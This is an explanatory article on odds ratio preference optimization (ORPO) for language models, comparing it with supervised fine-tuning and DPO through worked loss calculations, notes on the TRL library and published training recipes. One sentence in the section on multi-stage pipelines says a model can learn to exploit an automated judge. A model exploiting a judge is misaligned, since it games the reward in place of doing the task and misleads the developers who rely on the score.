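# Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO): Supervised and Preference Training in One Pass

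## Instruction tuning, preference pairs and the two-stage pipeline

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) turns a pretrained language model into an assistant in a single training run. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), researchers at KAIST in South Korea, proposed it in *ORPO* to replace the usual two runs, in which a model trains first on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse ones. ORPO combines both kinds of training in one loss (the number that training reduces) and doesn't need the frozen second copy of the model that the usual second run requires. Whether one run is a good replacement depends on what the two runs do and how much the second relies on the first.

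### What a pretrained model lacks

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling statute and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

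Making a pretrained language model bigger does not fix its failure to follow instructions, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion.

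### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which people also call instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens, SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −(1/m) · [ log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₘ) ]

Here p(y₁) is the probability the model gives the answer's first token given the prompt, p(y₂) is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30. Dividing by −3 gives an NLL of 0.77. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the NLL would be zero.

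Each SFT example supplies one target answer, and the loss has no term for answers the model should avoid. Good targets are also expensive to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

### Preference pairs and the second stage

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the prompt asks how to get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt. The chosen answer might be "Rinse it in cold water, rub in some washing-up liquid, wait ten minutes and wash as usual." The rejected one might be "Coffee stains are a common problem, and many people wonder how to deal with them." Both are fluent and on topic, and a model could easily give either a high probability. The label records that the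 chosen answer is better as a whole, whereas the SFT loss trains the model token by token towards a single text.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to score the chosen answer in each pair above the rejected one, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT this way, starting from a model already trained with SFT.

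Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to make the expected reward as high as possible minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers from the model in training, π, has moved from that of a frozen reference model, π_ref. For any reward r this problem has a known best solution. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

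r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The link to the pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. Under it, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(difference of their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and a loss remains that needs only the two language models:

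L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] ), with s(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The shift s(y) measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since the developers froze the reference copy.

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability then rises by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 10. With β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the input to σ is 2 and the loss drops to 0.13. With β = 0.5, their value for summarisation, the input is 10 and the loss is practically zero, so this pair has almost no further effect on training.

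*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats this KL limit as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add that the limit holds only at the loss's optimum and does not constrain the training steps before it. They attribute DPO's tendency to overfit to this.

Still, training seems to need some limit on how far it pushes down rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the push does not weaken once a pair is in the right order. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model filled its answers with the word "when". They attributed this to the unconstrained minimisation of the rejected answer's likelihood. ORPO also pushes rejected answers down and has no reference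 model to hold it back, so it runs the same risk.

### Why DPO normally follows SFT

In practice, π_ref is nearly always the SFT model, and training starts from a second copy of it. Mathematically, π_ref could also be the raw pretrained model.

One reason is that, in the standard procedure, the answers people compare are samples from the SFT model, so that model is the natural point from which to measure shifts. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had pairs from an unknown model, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model, on the chosen answers alone and used the result as the reference for DPO. They did this to narrow the gap between the model that had produced the answers and the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi write that when this gap is wide, the reward DPO derives is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model gives a very small probability.

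The form of the DPO loss is another reason to run SFT first. The loss depends on the difference between two shifts in log-probability from the reference model, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. It can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. Minimizing it therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to write answers like the chosen ones, so SFT teaches this beforehand. The KL penalty also keeps the model close to the reference, so the reference should already be able to answer questions.

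A widely copied open example of this two-stage pipeline is *Zephyr* (2023), a recipe for turning the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model into an assistant. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) follows it in its experiments, with SFT on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations, and then preference training of the SFT model on UltraFeedback. The second stage changes manner as much as content. Asked for a roast, the *Zephyr* model after SFT delivers insults about the user's taste in music and burnt chicken. After DPO it offers "constructive criticism" about creativity and communication skills, which is politer but arguably further from what the user wanted.

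### Summed and averaged log-probability

In DPO's loss, π(y|x) is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. ORPO instead uses the average token log-probability, as the NLL does. The sum and the average can rank two answers differently.

ORPO's formulas use the average likelihood P(y|x), which is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, or e raised to the power of their average log-probability. If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1, the sum is −200, the average is −1, and P is 0.37. If a second answer has 100 tokens at −1.2 each, the sum is −120, the average is −1.2, and P is 0.30. The short answer is far more probable as a whole, but the long one has the higher P because each of its tokens is likelier. The formulas also use 1 − P, which would be indistinguishable from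 1 if P were the probability of the whole answer, about 10⁻⁸⁷ for the long one.

Meng and colleagues point out that longer answers have lower summed log-probabilities, so when the chosen answer is the longer of the two, a loss that compares raw sums has to inflate the probability of long texts to put it ahead. When they removed length normalisation from their own loss, the model produced longer and worse answers. DPO avoids part of the problem because it subtracts the reference model's sum over the same tokens, but a gain of 0.05 per token still shifts the result by 10 for a 200-token answer and only 5 for a 100-token one.

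### Datasets and benchmarks

Two sets of preference pairs recur in the experiments on ORPO. One is HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and picked one of the model's answers at each step. Some workers wanted help and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful answer, which serves as the rejected one in the pair. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) reports that HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing.

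*UltraFeedback* (2023) replaces the human labeller with a language model, which rates several answers to a prompt at once and gives them fine-grained scores. Hong and colleagues used a binarised version, which reduces the ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt.

The scores in the comparisons come mostly from automatic judges. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 questions, and a stronger language model decides whether each answer beats a fixed opponent's. The score is the percentage of wins. The opponent is text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, in version 1.0 and GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Hong and colleagues report that Zephyr β scores 90.6% on version 1.0 and 11.0% on version 2.0.

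The AlpacaEval judge also favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, and the benchmark then computes a win rate without the length effect. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. It can also reverse the order of two models. In the leaderboard extract that Meng and colleagues show, Llama-3-70B-Instruct has the longest answers and Claude 3 Opus the shortest. Llama has the higher raw win rate, 33.2% to 29.1%, but Claude leads by 40.5% to 34.4% when length is controlled. Raw and length-controlled win rates are therefore not directly comparable.

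MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, with follow-up turns, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge model to check whether each answer follows verifiable instructions, such as a minimum number of words.

The reward-model win rate needs no outside judge either. Researchers train a reward model on preference pairs, use it to score two models' answers to the same prompts, and report how often the first model's answer scores higher. This takes little enough compute for many small runs, but it is the weakest of these measures. Hong and colleagues trained their reward model on each of the datasets they also used to train the competing language models, so a high win rate shows that a method fits the preferences in that dataset, but not whether people would like the answers.

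## The case for one training pass, and the ORPO loss step by step

The argument for a single run starts from the SFT loss, which has no term for answers the model should avoid. Hong and colleagues write that loss as cross-entropy, which is the NLL with the whole vocabulary written out. At each position of a chosen answer, the formula multiplies every token's log-probability by 1 if it is the answer's next token and by 0 otherwise. Only the answer's own tokens contribute to the loss, so it doesn't directly penalize any others.

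Cross-entropy does affect other tokens indirectly, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. In the coffee-stain pair above, the chosen answer starts with "Rinse" and the rejected one with "Coffee". As SFT makes "Rinse" more probable as the first word, "Coffee" tends to become less probable. This effect ends with the first word. During SFT the model never has to continue an answer that begins "Coffee stains are", so the probability of "a common problem" after those words changes only as a by-product of training on other answers. Those answers are fluent and on topic, like the rejected one, so training on them may well make the rest of the rejected answer more probable.

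### The OPT-350M pilot

Hong and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by fine-tuning OPT-350M, an open pretrained model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen answers of HH-RLHF. In each batch they also measured the log-probability of the rejected answers, without training on them. Both log-probabilities rose together, and the rejected answers ended up about as probable as the chosen ones, sometimes more so.

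They take the result to mean that SFT moved the model towards the intended domain, here dialogue, but did not train it to favour the answers people had preferred, because nothing in the loss penalised the others.

One would expect the probabilities of both answers to rise together on this dataset, because both answers in an HH-RLHF pair reply to the same conversation and come from a language model acting as an assistant. A small pretrained model has seen little text in that format, so early training should raise the probability of almost any text written in it. The pilot also measured only probabilities, not whether the model's own answers got better or worse.

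The pilot is also a good reason to run DPO after SFT, so it doesn't by itself favour one training run over two. The case for one run also requires that a small penalty on the rejected answers during SFT can replace the second stage. Hong and colleagues claim that a "minor penalty" is "sufficient", and they kept that wording in the version published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024. The pilot can't establish this, so the evidence has to come from comparing the performance of models trained this way with that of two-stage models.

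They had some reason to expect it. In several 2023 studies, researchers had built capable assistants with SFT alone, using small, carefully filtered sets of answers. In one study, a curated part of a preference dataset was enough. If SFT on good answers already produces most of the desired behavior, the remaining correction might be small. Hong and colleagues argue that these studies left the role of SFT in preference training poorly understood, and they ran the pilot to examine it.

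### Unlikelihood training, PRO and ULMA

The idea of adding a penalty to the NLL comes from unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to stop models repeating themselves. At each position, the method adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for every token in a set of unwanted tokens, such as those that have just appeared, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 2.3 when p is 0.9. Li and colleagues applied the method to inconsistent dialogue in 2020.

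Unlikelihood training requires someone to list the unwanted tokens. Hong and colleagues wanted a penalty that adapts to each prompt without such a list. A preference pair makes this possible because the rejected answer is an example of what to avoid. In *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, a post announcing the method, Hong cites both unlikelihood training and DPO as inspirations.

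Others had merged SFT with preference training before ORPO. Preference ranking optimization (PRO), by Song and colleagues in 2023, adds a softmax over a set of ranked answers to the NLL loss. Unified language model alignment (ULMA), by Cai and colleagues in the same year, combines example answers with judgements of single answers and does not need pairs. ORPO's contribution is therefore a particular penalty, built from the odds ratio, and the claim that this penalty can be weak and needs no reference model.

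### Odds, odds ratio and loss

ORPO's penalty starts from the average likelihood P(y|x) of each answer, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and turns it into odds:

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

odds ratio = odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)

An average likelihood of 0.5 gives odds of 1, 0.8 gives odds of 4, and 0.2 gives odds of 0.25. Because P is an average over tokens, it is safer to think of the odds as belonging to a typical token of the answer. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the answer than not to generate it, which would be right if P were the probability of the whole answer. For any text of normal length, that reading is far off. A 200-token answer with P = 0.40 has odds of 0.67, yet the probability that the model writes exactly that answer is about 10⁻⁸⁰.

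The loss for one preference pair is

L_ORPO = NLL(chosen) + λ · L_OR, with L_OR = −log σ( log odds ratio )

Here σ is the same function as in DPO's loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a batch, the loss is the average over its pairs. If r is the odds ratio, the penalty simplifies to

L_OR = log(1 + 1/r)

When the model gives both answers the same odds, the odds ratio is 1 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.693. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the odds ratio grows, and rises without limit as the ratio falls towards zero.

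This formula uses only one model because ORPO compares the two answers' current probabilities, whereas DPO compares how far those probabilities have shifted from a reference model. The formula also includes the NLL of the chosen answer, which DPO's pipeline minimizes in an earlier training run.

The paper is a safer source than Hong's post for the signs in the loss. The post puts a minus sign in front of the whole sum and drops the one inside L_OR, which leaves the penalty unchanged. But it also describes L_SFT as the conventional NLL, and minimizing the negative NLL would make the chosen answers less probable. The post's formula works only if L_SFT stands for the log-likelihood.

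### One training step

As an example, a prompt might have six tokens, its chosen answer three and its rejected answer two. Before training, Hong and colleagues remove pairs in which the two answers are identical or one is empty. An empty answer has no tokens to average. Identical answers always have an odds ratio of 1, so the penalty stays at 0.693 whatever the model does and provides no gradient.

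The model then makes two forward passes, one over the prompt followed by the chosen answer and one over the prompt followed by the rejected answer. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the trainer looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The prediction for an answer's first token therefore comes from the position of the prompt's last token.

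Here the texts are nine and eight tokens long, so the trainer pads the shorter one with a dummy token to fit both into one block of numbers. It then masks the padding and the prompt, which leaves them out of the averages. Only the tokens of the answers remain. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average log | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | −2.749 | −0.916 | 0.40 |
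| Rejected | 0.45, 0.2 | −2.408 | −1.204 | 0.30 |

As in the earlier example, the sums and the averages rank the two answers in opposite order.

The odds of the chosen answer are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667, and those of the rejected answer are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. Their ratio is 1.556, and its logarithm is 0.442. Applying σ gives 0.609, and the negative logarithm of that is the penalty, 0.496. The NLL of the chosen answer, its average log-probability with the sign reversed, is 0.916. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.916 + 0.1 × 0.496 = 0.966.

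Finally, the trainer calculates how a small change in each model parameter would alter this total, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Hong and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a maximum learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. Both terms push the chosen answer's probability up, but only the penalty pushes the rejected answer's down, by an amount that depends on the penalty's gradient and on λ.

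The same calculation for other values of P gives a feel for how much each term matters at λ = 0.1.

| P chosen | P rejected | Log odds ratio | Penalty | NLL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.442 | 0.496 | 0.916 | 0.966 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.986 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.792 | 0.154 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.847 | 0.357 | 0.693 | 0.729 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.762 |

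The last row resembles the end of the pilot, with both answers more probable than before and equally probable. Its total of 0.762 is well below the 0.966 of the first row, where the model ranks the answers correctly but gives both less probability. So at this weight the loss still falls when both probabilities rise together. The penalty only favors raising the chosen answer alone, since keeping the rejected answer at 0.30 while the chosen one reaches 0.50 lowers the total by a further 0.03.

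Hong and colleagues repeated the pilot with the full ORPO loss, on the same model and dataset. This time the log-probability of the rejected answers fell during training, while that of the chosen answers rose about as much as it had with SFT alone. The log odds ratio grew steadily. These results are the clearest sign that one loss can teach the domain and the preference together. But the run used λ = 1.0, ten times the weight they used for their Mistral models, so it doesn't show that a small penalty is enough to make the two log-probabilities diverge.

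### How the loss limits the push on rejected answers

ORPO has no reference model, so it needs another way to limit how far it lowers the probability of rejected answers. Otherwise, it could break down as the unlikelihood baseline of Rafailov and colleagues did.

ORPO's penalty flattens as the rejected answer's probability falls, which helps limit how hard training pushes that probability down. In the worked example, cutting the rejected answer's P from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the penalty from 0.496 to 0.154. Dividing P by three again, to 0.033, lowers the penalty only to 0.050. In the loss that Rafailov and colleagues tested, each division by three lowers the loss by the same 1.1 before weighting. DPO's loss flattens in the same way as ORPO's, but the flattening depends on how far the probabilities have shifted from the reference model's.

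The NLL term probably helps too, because an update that damages the model's general command of language also makes the chosen answers less probable, which raises the loss. It can't be the only protection, since the unlikelihood baseline also had a term that raised the chosen answers' probability and still broke down. Hong acknowledges in a post that ORPO has no reference model to keep a "center point" and that too large a margin between the answers leads to degeneration. Hong presents the odds ratio as the remedy, but that claim depends on how its gradient compares with a probability ratio's.

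### How TRL computes the loss

Many people who train with ORPO use TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library. Its *ORPO Trainer* documentation page lists a setting called beta, with a default of 0.1, which is the paper's λ. The page adds that the code calls the same quantity alpha. Raising beta strengthens the penalty. This setting is easy to confuse with DPO's β, which works in the opposite direction because raising it keeps the model closer to its reference.

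According to an earlier edition of Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, TRL stacks the chosen and rejected texts into one batch and sends them through the model together instead of running two forward passes in sequence. This is faster when the model's parameters are spread over several GPUs, though the amount of text to process stays the same. To mask the prompt tokens, the trainer builds labels for each text in which a special value replaces those tokens.

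Bakshi (2024), in *Paper Math and Summary*, reprints TRL's function for the penalty as it stood in April 2024 and matches it to the formula line by line. The function receives the two average log-probabilities and never forms the odds themselves. It uses the fact that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference:

log odds ratio = [ log P(chosen) − log P(rejected) ] − [ log(1 − P(chosen)) − log(1 − P(rejected)) ]

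For the worked pair, the first bracket is −0.916 + 1.204 = 0.288. The second is −0.511 + 0.357 = −0.154. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.442, as before.

The function then takes the logarithm of σ of this number and multiplies it by beta, which gives −0.0496 for the worked pair. The comments in the code call this the ORPO loss for each example, but it is only the weighted penalty with its sign reversed, without the NLL. The full loss is the NLL minus this value, 0.916 − (−0.0496) = 0.966. Someone who copies the function into their own trainer and adds its result to the NLL would reward the model for preferring rejected answers.

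A second possible mistake is using summed log-probabilities in the penalty instead of averages. TRL's helper for computing log-probabilities returns sums by default. With sums, P would be so small that the computer would round 1 − P to exactly 1, and the second bracket would be zero. The odds ratio would then become a plain probability ratio without raising an error, and the differences between the two answers would be far larger than the method is designed for.

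The logs also need careful reading. Hugging Face lists the quantities the trainer records, and for the worked pair, with beta at 0.1, they would have the following values.

| Name in the logs | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| log_odds_chosen | log odds ratio | 0.442 |
| log_odds_ratio | log σ of the log odds ratio | −0.496 |
| nll_loss | NLL from the SFT part of the loss | 0.916 |
| rewards/chosen | beta × average log-probability, chosen | −0.092 |
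| rewards/rejected | beta × average log-probability, rejected | −0.120 |
| rewards/margins | difference between the two rewards | 0.029 |

The log_odds_ratio column holds the penalty with its sign reversed, so it is negative even when the model ranks every pair correctly, and it rises towards zero as training succeeds. The log odds ratio itself is in log_odds_chosen. ORPO has no reward model, and the logged "rewards" are log-probabilities multiplied by beta, so doubling beta doubles the logged margin even if the model is no better at telling the answers apart. Hugging Face advises users to look for a rising reward margin, which makes sense within one run but not between runs with different settings.

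### Does the NLL cover the prompt?

The worked value of 0.916 assumes that the NLL covers only the three tokens of the chosen answer. Whether a given trainer does this depends on its code. Hong and colleagues refer to the likelihood of the reference answers, which suggests answer tokens only, but they average over m, defined as "the length of sequence", which could include the prompt. Hugging Face describes nll_loss as a loss "over chosen responses", which also suggests answer tokens only but doesn't confirm it.

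EasyDeL, a separate library for training models in Google's JAX framework, has an ORPO trainer whose functions and logged quantities have nearly the same names as TRL's. Its NLL includes the prompt's tokens, because the code builds the targets from the whole input and masks only the padding (Zare Chavoshi, 2025, *Source code for easydel.trainers.odds_ratio_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*). The odds ratio uses the separate labels, which in TRL leave out the prompt. The close resemblance makes it likely that TRL works the same way, but doesn't prove it, and the code may differ between versions.

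If the NLL covers the prompt, ORPO's single run trains the model to write users' messages as well as answers. In HH-RLHF, some of those messages are crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harmful replies, so the model would be trained to write those too.

The balance between the two terms changes too. Suppose the six prompt tokens have an average log-probability of −2.303, or a typical probability of 0.10. The NLL over all nine tokens is (6 × 2.303 + 3 × 0.916) / 9 = 1.840, and the total loss is 1.890 instead of 0.966. Each answer token now has a ninth of the NLL's weight instead of a third, while the penalty is unchanged, so a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.3 relative to the loss on the chosen answer. In general, λ is effectively multiplied by the combined length of the prompt and answer divided by the length of the answer. This factor is close to 1 for a short question with a long reply and can be very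 large when the prompt is a document and the answer is one line.

Two trainers with the same λ can therefore apply penalties of quite different strength, and the strength can also vary between pairs in one dataset. A user can tell from the logs which kind of trainer they have. With one pair per batch, dividing rewards/chosen by beta and reversing the sign gives the NLL of the answer alone, which is 0.916 for the worked pair. If nll_loss is also 0.916, it excludes the prompt, whereas a value like 1.840 means the prompt is included.

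## The case for keeping supervised and preference training separate

ORPO's loss can teach a model both a domain and a preference in one training run, yet developers who publish their recipes have mostly used several. In *WildTrace*'s (2026) experiments, Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), goes through SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) follows Ai2's recipe for the smaller OLMo 2 1B, SFT followed by DPO. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for code, describe pipelines that go from SFT to reinforcement learning. According to *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), this is the typical order for reasoning models.

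In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained the open pretrained model GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages: SFT, six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, code, instructions and tool use, and finally RLHF on open-ended answers. They mostly put rewards that a program can check early and judgements of quality last, because a model can learn to exploit a judge and a late stage gives it less time to do so. They also argue that SFT "is not merely a warm-up". After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 84.2 for the finished GLM-4.5-Air that the original developer released. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored lower, at 68.2 against 73.9.

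ORPO would fit awkwardly into such a pipeline. It could replace the SFT stage, but seven more rounds of training would then follow its preference training. Chang and colleagues point out that the order of stages doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. Hong and colleagues left the effect of running other alignment methods after ORPO to future work.

These recipes show what experienced teams trust, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of separate stages with a single run. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time). The arguments for separate stages therefore need to be judged on their merits.

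### Comparisons teach more once the model can answer

The *Zephyr* team tested the order directly. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B in four ways and scored each model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 1.0.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers from the preference data | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

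DPO without SFT failed badly, partly because of format. When asked a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, the DPO-only model answered correctly but then kept going, printing empty markers for system, user and assistant turns. *Zephyr* concludes in its appendix that SFT is required before DPO. The table is less clear on how much DPO adds after SFT, because the gain on AlpacaEval is 0.4 points, with an error margin of about 1.2.

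DPO trains only on the contrast between two answers, and both usually follow the assistant format and stop where they should. At the start of training, the effects of these shared features largely cancel out, so DPO does little to teach the format to a model that doesn't already know it.

Preference pairs are also more useful when they show mistakes the model makes. Ai2 built the pairs for OLMo 2 1B from its own SFT model's answers. A pretrained model can't supply good pairs of this kind, so ORPO normally has to learn from comparisons between other models' answers.

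Defenders of ORPO can reply that the *Zephyr* result is evidence against using DPO on a raw model, not against ORPO. ORPO's NLL term trains on the chosen answer alone, so the training signal from formatting shared by both answers doesn't cancel, and the model learns the format from the first step.

Other researchers have kept supervised training ahead of preference training within a single run. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that adds α times the DPO loss to (1 − α) times the SFT loss, where α is the average likelihood of the answer. For a chosen answer with P = 0.05, the SFT loss gets 95% of the weight, and for one with P = 0.60, the DPO loss gets 60%. This method still needs DPO's reference model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) lets the weight of the preference loss grow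 with the share of training completed. ORPO's λ stays constant, so its penalty has full weight even while the model is still learning to answer.

### Drift and the reference model

DPO's reference model comes from the KL penalty in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues write that this penalty keeps the model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

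ORPO relies on its NLL term to preserve what the model could do before preference training. Alfano and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the NLL term keeps the model near the answers in the dataset, whereas DPO tends to move probability towards answers that appear in no pair. They also show that ORPO's penalty fits the same general formula as DPO's loss if the reference model gives every answer equal probability. Such a reference contains no information about the model's earlier abilities, so the NLL term has to preserve them.

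Neither loss has a term for prompts outside the training data. If the preference pairs contain no arithmetic, small updates are the main protection for the model's arithmetic. *CWM* describes a more direct safeguard, in which about 30% of the SFT data repeats material from an earlier training phase.

The reference model is also a weaker anchor than it sounds. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, minimising the loss of DPO or a close relative cannot improve the model on prompts where the reference was poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference was already ideal.

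Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 70% of comparisons, and the reference model produces them in the ratio 7 to 3. DPO's loss is lowest when σ(β × the difference in shifts) equals 0.7, which requires a difference of 0.85/β. With β = 0.1, the difference is 8.5, and the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of nearly 4,800. The model almost stops giving B, although its original balance matched people's preferences. With β = 5, the largest value Rafailov and colleagues tried, the factor is only 1.2. So the reference model limits drift well only if β is large enough, much as the balance between ORPO's two losses depends on λ.

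### Example answers without a rejected counterpart

Most example answers are not paired with a worse answer. Chang and colleagues gathered 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets. The *Zephyr* team had about 200,000 conversations for SFT and rated answers to 64,000 prompts for DPO. A two-stage pipeline can use both unpaired examples and preference data.

ORPO as published trains only on preference pairs. Hong and colleagues used about 61,000 of them for their Mistral models, and they suspect that this small amount of data is why the models are weak in code and mathematics. They still consider it an advantage of ORPO that a pretrained model can become a capable assistant from preference data alone.

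A developer could also include unpaired examples in an ORPO run and switch the penalty off for them, since the NLL needs only the good answer. This keeps the single run, but the developer must then choose the proportion of paired to unpaired examples. Alternatively, a weaker model could write a rejected answer to each prompt. That takes extra computing, and the trained model might learn to avoid the weaker model's style rather than its mistakes.

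### Separate learning rates and stopping points

Supervised and preference training often use very different settings. The *Zephyr* team used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, a fortyfold difference. For Olmo 3 7B, *WildTrace* reports a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ over two epochs (passes through the data) of SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ over one epoch of DPO. Large steps suit a model that still has to learn a new format, but smaller steps are better for correcting one that already works.

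ORPO has to use one schedule for both supervised and preference training. Hong and colleagues chose a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, between the 1 × 10⁻⁵ of their SFT runs and the 5 × 10⁻⁶ of their DPO runs. They present it as an advantage that only the learning rate and the number of epochs need choosing, but λ needs choosing too.

A single run also has a single stopping point. Hong and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs and, for all models except Mistral, kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. In the worked pair at λ = 0.1, the NLL makes up 95% of the total loss, so choosing by loss mostly means choosing the best point for SFT. At that point, the model's ranking of the answers may still be improving or may already have peaked.

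Keeping the stages separate makes it easier to repeat preference training without repeating supervised training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports DPO runs with different random seeds on one fixed SFT model. A developer can also try several values of β on the same SFT model, whereas each new λ means repeating the whole ORPO run. Developers can also test the model between stages to find where a problem arose. Chang and colleagues could see that their first round of reinforcement learning raised the GPQA score by 5.3 points and lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2.8.

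But the stages aren't independent. The *Zephyr* team's best model was trained with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and when they ran SFT for longer, extended DPO training made the results worse. The two stages therefore have to be tuned together, which weakens the case for separate control.

### Which distributions minimise each loss

Suppose training continued until each loss was as low as possible. Yin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has only three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer is chosen and the second rejected. The third answer is never compared with another. If each answer is a single token, ORPO's P is the answer's probability, and the losses are as follows.

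| Chosen, rejected, never compared | SFT | DPO (β = 1) | ORPO (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 (reference) | 1.204 | 0.693 | 1.250 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SFT loss reaches its minimum only when the model puts all its probability on the chosen answer. The DPO loss is zero whenever the rejected answer has no probability and the chosen answer has some. A model that puts 0.8 on a third answer, outside the preference pair, and the rest on the chosen answer therefore has the same DPO loss as a model that always gives the chosen answer.

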